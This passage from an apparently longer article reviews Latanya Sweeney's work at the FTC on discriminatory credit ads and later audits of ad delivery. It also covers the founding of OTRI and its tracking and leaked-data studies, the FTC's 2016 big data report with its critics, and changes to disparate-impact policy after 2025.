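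The GE Capital case shows that a lender can break the law by leaving people out of an offer. But the company had used explicit rules to exclude existing customers, which is different from an automated network showing ads to strangers. Swire also acknowledged that regulators had long required lenders to advertise through Black and Hispanic media to make up for past neglect, yet objected to steering minority borrowers towards worse loans. He and Chanin had looked for an authoritative account of where such outreach becomes steering, and had found none. He made a good case that lenders should not assume advertising is exempt, but not that the placements in the study were illegal. The FTC's 2016 report gave a similar example, quoted in Nextgov's *FTC Warns Targeted Ads and Big Data Can Be Civil Rights Issues* (2016), of a single woman who qualifies for a prime card but sees ads only for a subprime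 one.

Christopher Calabrese, legislative counsel for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told the workshop that people should be able to find out what assumptions companies make about them. This bears on ECOA because someone who never sees an offer has no reason to complain about missing it. The ACLU later helped bring legal challenges against Facebook over advertisers' ability to choose who saw ads for housing, jobs and credit. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers target such ads by age, sex or postal code. Because the parties settled, no court decided in those cases whether ad placement can breach ECOA.

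Sweeney's proposed exclusivity check would be hard to apply to obscure sites, where she reported the most ads for criticized cards, because nobody has good information about their audiences. It would work best on popular sites, where publishers already know their readers. A network that withheld a credit ad because a site's visitors were mostly Black would also be taking race into account, which Chanin warned about. Using the index to audit a campaign afterwards would be easier to defend.

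### The Miami newspapers

On October 29, Sweeney, by then a former Chief Technologist, returned to the FTC to present related work with Zang at its *Fraud Affects Every Community Workshop* (2014). They had compared the websites of the Miami Herald and the Spanish-language El Nuevo Herald, which shared an owner and an ad network. They collected 60 ads from the first and 51 from the second at a single point in time.

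Almost all the Miami Herald's ads were in English, while 63 percent of El Nuevo Herald's were in Spanish. The Miami Herald had more general shopping ads, and El Nuevo Herald had more for phone service and fast food. Advertisers choose the language of their ads, so the two sites were bound to differ somewhat. One ad made Sweeney and Zang wonder about exposure to fraud, although Sweeney said they were not accusing the advertiser of it. They saw the ad once on the English site and twice on the Spanish one, but the samples were too small for that difference to be meaningful.

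Sweeney and Zang also planned to find out whether ads in categories prone to fraud, such as prize promotions and debt relief, appeared more often on sites with exclusive audiences. As a first step, they looked at 15 popular sites with words like "prize" or "lottery" in their names. The sites drew different groups, and one, mywebprize.com, was exclusive to people over 45 with incomes below $25,000. They had not yet connected the ads to audiences, and Sweeney described that work as ongoing.

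### Later audits of ad delivery

Other researchers have since come closer to identifying the cause by running controlled experiments. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta created simulated web users who differed only in the sex listed in their Google ad settings. Google showed ads for a coaching service for highly paid executives 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. Because the researchers had assigned the sexes at random, they could attribute the difference to the setting, but they could not tell whether the advertiser or Google was responsible.

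Researchers can remove that uncertainty by buying the ads themselves, as Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues did in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They ran different job ads on Facebook with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. Some of their test ads used images that were too transparent for people to see but that software could still detect. Facebook still delivered these ads to different audiences, so its system was using the image itself to predict who would be interested, not only responding to clicks.

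Competition between advertisers can have a similar effect. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) ran an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it. Other advertisers' bids made women more expensive to reach, and the system prioritized cheap views.

The closest parallel to the credit card study is a 2024 audit by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann. They paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for comparable public universities, much as Sweeney and Zang had compared criticized cards with praised ones. Facebook's parent company, Meta, showed the for-profit colleges' ads to a larger share of Black users, although the researchers had targeted both ads at the same audience.

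By then Meta had agreed, in a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, to build a system that brings the audience for a housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. It later extended the system to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested it in 2025 and found that it reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person.

These experiments show that an ad network can produce a disparity by race or sex that the advertiser did not ask for, but not that this happened to Omega Psi Phi. Most of them tested Facebook, which has a lot of data about each user, while MixRank's archive recorded ads on Google's network that did not depend on the visitor. The bids and the network's records for the 2014 credit card ads could still have shown whether the issuers, the network or both were responsible.

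## The 2016 big data report and the FTC's technology research office

Two projects that the FTC completed after Sweeney left are arguably part of her legacy: a research office that opened in March 2015 and a report on big data published in January 2016. She probably had little to do with the office. Her influence on the report is easier to trace, but it comes mostly from research she did before joining the agency.

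### From the Mobile Technology Unit to OTRI

The FTC created its Mobile Technology Unit (MTU) in 2012 to deal with the spread of smartphones. The unit published reports on the privacy of children's apps and on mobile shopping, according to JD Supra.

The FTC announced a successor, the Office of Technology Research and Investigation (OTRI), on March 23, 2015, according to Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation*. It made the announcement in blog posts by Jessica Rich, who ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, and Ashkan Soltani, who had taken over from Sweeney in November 2014. In its press release, the FTC said OTRI would support all of its consumer protection work, including privacy, connected cars, smart homes, new payment methods and "algorithmic transparency", meaning the ability to find out how automated systems reach their decisions.

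OTRI was largely built from the MTU. About 15 lawyers and technologists would move from the MTU, and the FTC planned to hire only two more staff and a handful of interns, according to Nextgov's *FTC Launches Investigative Arm to Tackle Internet of Things, Big Data*. Kristin Cohen, the head of the MTU, stayed in charge. The new posts were a research coordinator, a two-year technology policy fellowship and technical internships. OTRI belonged to Rich's bureau, not to the Chief Technologist.

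Soltani told Nextgov that Ramirez already wanted to expand the agency's technical skills when she hired him, and that he shared the goal. He had previously been a staff technologist on the FTC's investigations of Google, Facebook and Twitter. He thought that perhaps "a handful" of people in Washington could do what he did. In an interview for Nextgov's *Meet FTC's Chief Geek* (2015), he said he wanted to build a "hacker" culture at the agency, meaning a willingness to take unfamiliar technology apart and see how it works.

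The FTC did not credit Sweeney with planning the Office of Technology Research and Investigation (OTRI) in its press release, nor did Soltani in his interviews. When Sweeney left, Ramirez thanked her mainly for helping the agency "better protect sensitive consumer information", as quoted in IAPP's *Ashkan Soltani Named FTC's New Chief Technology Officer*. Ramirez traced the office to the Mobile Technology Unit (MTU) in *Opening Remarks of FTC Chairwoman Edith Ramirez* (2016). In her own account of the job, Sweeney mentions the fellowship and the blog but no research office.

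This silence is weak evidence, because officials opening a new office have little reason to praise somebody who has left. Planning for a March launch may also have begun while Sweeney was still there. The internships resemble her summer fellowship, and in May 2014 she had argued on the FTC blog that an agency that did its own research could spot problems with new technology early. But the FTC already had 15 people studying phones and did not need her to suggest that they study other devices. At most, she seems to have strengthened the case for an office that Ramirez, Rich and Soltani set up.

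### Two studies from OTRI

Like Sweeney and her fellows, OTRI's researchers tested technology from the outside. *Cross-Device Tracking* (Brookman, Rouge and colleagues, 2017) examines how much a user could learn about companies that link one person's phone, computer and tablet. If someone signs in on two devices with the same email address, a company can link the devices, even if it receives only a hash of the address. Without a shared login, it can compare other signals. If a phone shares an internet address with one computer during office hours and with another at night and on weekends, all three devices probably belong to the same person.

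The researchers set up two simulated computers on one local network, invented a person who used both, and visited 100 popular websites twice on each machine. Both machines connected to 861 of the same outside domains. Sixteen of the sites shared identifying information with other companies, in plain or hashed form. The sites' privacy policies contained little explicit discussion of cross-device tracking.

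These figures show only that companies could match a person's devices. The matching happens on the companies' own servers, so Brookman and colleagues could not establish that any company had used the data for this purpose. Sweeney had met the same obstacle in her studies of ads. The invented person also opened an account on every site that allowed it. Few real people would do this, so an ordinary user would have given these sites fewer chances to share an email address.

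OTRI also ran an experiment on identity theft, which Yeung and Salsburg described in *Tracking the Use of Leaked Consumer Data*. The staff invented about 100 consumers with email accounts, passwords and credit card numbers or other means of payment. They posted the details publicly, then posted them again in a different format and at a different time of day.

| | First posting | Second posting |
|---|---|---|
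| Views | about 100 | about 550 |
| Time until the first attempt to use the data | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Attempts in the following week | 119 | 1,108 |

The researchers recorded only one attempt in the week before the first posting. In the two weeks after it, people tried to charge $12,825.53 to the cards, counting repeated attempts and preauthorizations.

The nine-minute figure became the headline result, and US-CERT, the government's cybersecurity team, repeated it in *FTC Releases Alert on Identity Theft* (2017). But it is the faster of only two results, and a Twitter bot had picked up the second posting, which helps explain the extra views. The experiment is good evidence that thieves use leaked data, but it is a weak basis for estimating how quickly they usually do so.

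Neither study took up the questions about discrimination that Sweeney and Zang had raised.

### The Office of Technology

In February 2023, under Chair Lina Khan, the FTC launched an Office of Technology with its own permanent staff and resources, run by Chief Technology Officer Stephanie Nguyen. Sweeney, by contrast, had been an adviser with four summer fellows. The new office would double the number of technologists at the agency, according to FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology*, and its work would include supporting investigations and advising staff on policy. Khan presented it as the next step in a century of building expertise at the FTC. The office opened more than eight years after Sweeney left, so it would be a stretch to count it among her results.

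The FTC replaced Nguyen in February 2025, after Andrew Ferguson became chair. Jody Godoy reported for Reuters that her successor was Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Bureau Directors*, an undated FTC leadership list, names Ian Mason as Acting Chief Technology Officer in the Office of Technology. The office therefore survived the change of administration, and Denton has apparently left the post. The list does not show whether the office kept the staff it had under Khan.

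### Four questions for companies

The commissioners voted 4–0 to issue the big data report in January 2016. The report drew on the September 2014 workshop where Sweeney and Zang had spoken, the March 2014 seminar on consumer scores, public comments and outside research. The FTC focused on how companies use data rather than how they collect it. It suggested four questions for companies to ask themselves but made no new rules.

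The 2016 report advises companies to ask how well their data represent the population. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, people sent more than 20 million tweets about the storm. Most came from Manhattan, while few came from harder-hit places such as Coney Island and Rockaway, where fewer people had smartphones and the power was out. An agency that sent help to wherever the tweets came from would have missed the people who needed it most. Boston had a similar problem with an app that used residents' phones to detect potholes. People with low incomes were less likely to have smartphones, so the city gave the app to municipal workers who traveled through every neighborhood.

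The next question was whether a model repeats old biases. The FTC described a hospital that had used past admissions decisions to build a computer model for identifying good medical school applicants. The model reproduced the prejudices in those decisions.

Companies should also ask how accurate their predictions are. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked well at first but then became very inaccurate, perhaps because news stories about flu led healthy people to search for it. A lender can make a similar mistake by treating missed rent as a sign of a bad borrower when the tenant lawfully withheld the rent because the landlord did not provide heat.

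Finally, the FTC asked whether relying on an accurate prediction is fair. One company had found that employees who lived closer to work stayed longer in their jobs. Another decided not to use distance from work in hiring because neighborhoods differ in racial composition. This is the hardest of the four questions for a business, because better data will not resolve it and the company has to give up a prediction that works.

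The report's clearest change in legal interpretation concerned credit reporting. In 2011, FTC staff had said that information that does not identify a specific person cannot be a consumer report, the type of document the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. The commissioners rejected this in the report. A lender might, for instance, remove an applicant's name and send her postal code, shopping habits and social media use to an analytics firm, which scores people like her. If the lender uses the score to decide on her application, the FTC would probably treat it as a consumer report. Sweeney had spent years showing how little removing names protects people. The FTC's reasoning, however, depended on the firm having prepared the score for a decision about a particular person, not on re-identification.

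### Credit advertisements in the report

The FTC took a position close to Leonard Chanin's on the question the moderator had asked the workshop's legal panel. It wrote that, in most cases, advertising a credit offer to a particular community is unlikely by itself to violate ECOA if anyone can apply. This changes if the lending that follows involves disparate treatment or an unjustified disparate impact.

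The FTC added several warnings. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, prohibits statements in ads that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis such as race, from applying. Lenders that select people in advance for an offer must keep records of the offer and how they chose the recipients. Advertising can also affect who gets which loan, even when an offer is open to everyone, and the Justice Department has sometimes cited a lender's advertising choices as evidence of discrimination. For mortgages, a Fair Housing Act rule separately bans withholding loan information because of race or other protected characteristics.

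Under this standard, ad placements like those Sweeney and Zang reported could support a case built on a lender's own records, but could not prove a violation by themselves.

### Sweeney's research in the report

The FTC's report did not cite Sweeney and Zang's study, although the study bore directly on the question about credit ads. The FTC instead cited Christopher Calabrese's remarks at the workshop and Soltani's at the March 2014 seminar when it discussed the risk that low-income people would never see better financial offers. The lack of a published paper does not fully explain the omission, because the FTC cited other speakers from the workshop transcript. A more important reason may be that the talk had not established a disparity by race or income.

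In its 2016 big data report, the FTC used Sweeney's 2013 study of ads suggesting an arrest record as an example of how an algorithm can learn bias from human behavior. The main text calls her only "one academic", and a footnote gives her name but not her former post at the agency. The FTC acknowledged that she had not determined the cause, but it described only one of her possible explanations, that the public clicked on arrest ads more often for Black-associated names. It left out the possibility that the advertiser had chosen the wording.

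Another footnote is indirectly connected to Sweeney. It cites a ProPublica article, which reported that the Princeton Review often charged more for online tutoring in areas with many Asian residents. Four Harvard students published a study of the same prices in 2015 in *Technology Science*, the journal Sweeney edits.

### Objections to the report

Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted for the report and called it useful, but she added a separate statement about competition. She argued that businesses want accurate information because they lose customers when they make mistakes. If one lender wrongly decides that low-income people are bad prospects for a premium card, a rival with a better algorithm can win their business. She also thought poorer borrowers had the most to gain from new data, because lenders can already identify most creditworthy people with high incomes, while a good borrower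 with a low income may have little or no credit history.

Ohlhausen warned that "if we give undue credence to hypothetical harms", regulators might neglect real ones and discourage useful tools. The think tank TechFreedom reported this as a finding that the FTC had given such harms undue credence. Her wording was conditional, and her support for the report suggests she meant it as advice for later debates.

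TechFreedom's own criticism was harsher. Berin Szoka complained that no economists had taken part in the workshop and that the FTC had found few concrete examples of harm. He also said the agency had made too much of a news story about Staples charging different prices in different places, since online shoppers can easily compare prices. The FTC was more balanced on pricing than he allowed, citing in a footnote a White House report's argument that, in competitive markets, charging different prices should help disadvantaged groups if they are more sensitive to price.

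Szoka's criticism about legal uncertainty was stronger. The FTC wrote in its executive summary that companies "must not" sell data products to customers if they have reason to know the customers will use them to discriminate, but it wrote in the body of the report only that Section 5 "may also apply" in that case. A company selling data would want to know which statement to follow, and what "discriminatory" means for a product whose purpose is to distinguish between people.

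Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, welcomed the FTC's attention to the benefits of data. But he thought the agency had only speculated about the risks, and that existing law already covered them.

Castro was right that the report had more evidence for the benefits of prediction than for its harms. The report does describe real injuries. In one case, the FTC alleged that Sequoia One had sold payday loan applicants' financial details, and that a buyer had used them to take millions of dollars from people's bank accounts. But the alleged harm came from fraud, not a mistaken prediction. CompuCredit's cuts to credit limits are closer to an example of harm from prediction, but the FTC charged the company with hiding the practice, not with using an inaccurate model.

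The best reply to Ohlhausen is the FTC's point that some errors matter much more than others. Someone who receives an irrelevant ad for baby formula can throw it away. But the FTC also imagined a wireless company that asks all people who avoid social media for extra documents because a model rates them as 30 percent more likely to be identity thieves. People without the documents may lose the contract and never learn why.

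Competition might not solve this problem, because a prediction can be useful to a company while being wrong about almost everyone it affects. If 1 percent of other customers are identity thieves, then 1.3 percent of those who avoid social media are. The company would be right that this group is riskier, but 98.7 percent of the people it inconvenienced would be innocent. A rival would have a reason to treat the innocent customers better only if it could cheaply distinguish them from the thieves or if their business was worth the extra fraud.

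Competition among advertisers can even create the disparity, as it did in Lambrecht and Tucker's experiment with an ad for science careers. That finding and the later audits of Facebook have made the FTC's concern about ads look less hypothetical than in 2016.

### Disparate impact since 2025

The report's account of disparate impact describes the law and federal policy of 2016. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling on federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He directed the FTC's chair and the heads of other agencies that enforce ECOA to review pending cases that relied on the theory. The FTC is therefore unlikely to bring a new case based on disparate impact alone under his administration, though disparate treatment remains illegal.

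An executive order cannot amend ECOA and does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. But disparate-impact theory has a less secure basis in lending law than in housing law. The Supreme Court upheld it for the Fair Housing Act in June 2015 but has never decided whether it applies under ECOA, where it has rested largely on Regulation B.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed in November 2025 to state that ECOA does not permit disparate-impact claims. It also proposed to narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, so that encouraging one group to apply would not in itself count as unlawfully discouraging others. This would remove one of the main legal arguments against showing a good credit card offer only to certain communities. The 2016 report may not reflect the current text of Regulation B, which is worth checking before using the report as a guide.

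### Sweeney after the FTC

Sweeney returned to Harvard and stayed in contact with government. In June 2015 her students presented their research to regulators. The visit, like the earlier summer fellowship, fit her aim of bringing other people into technology policy.
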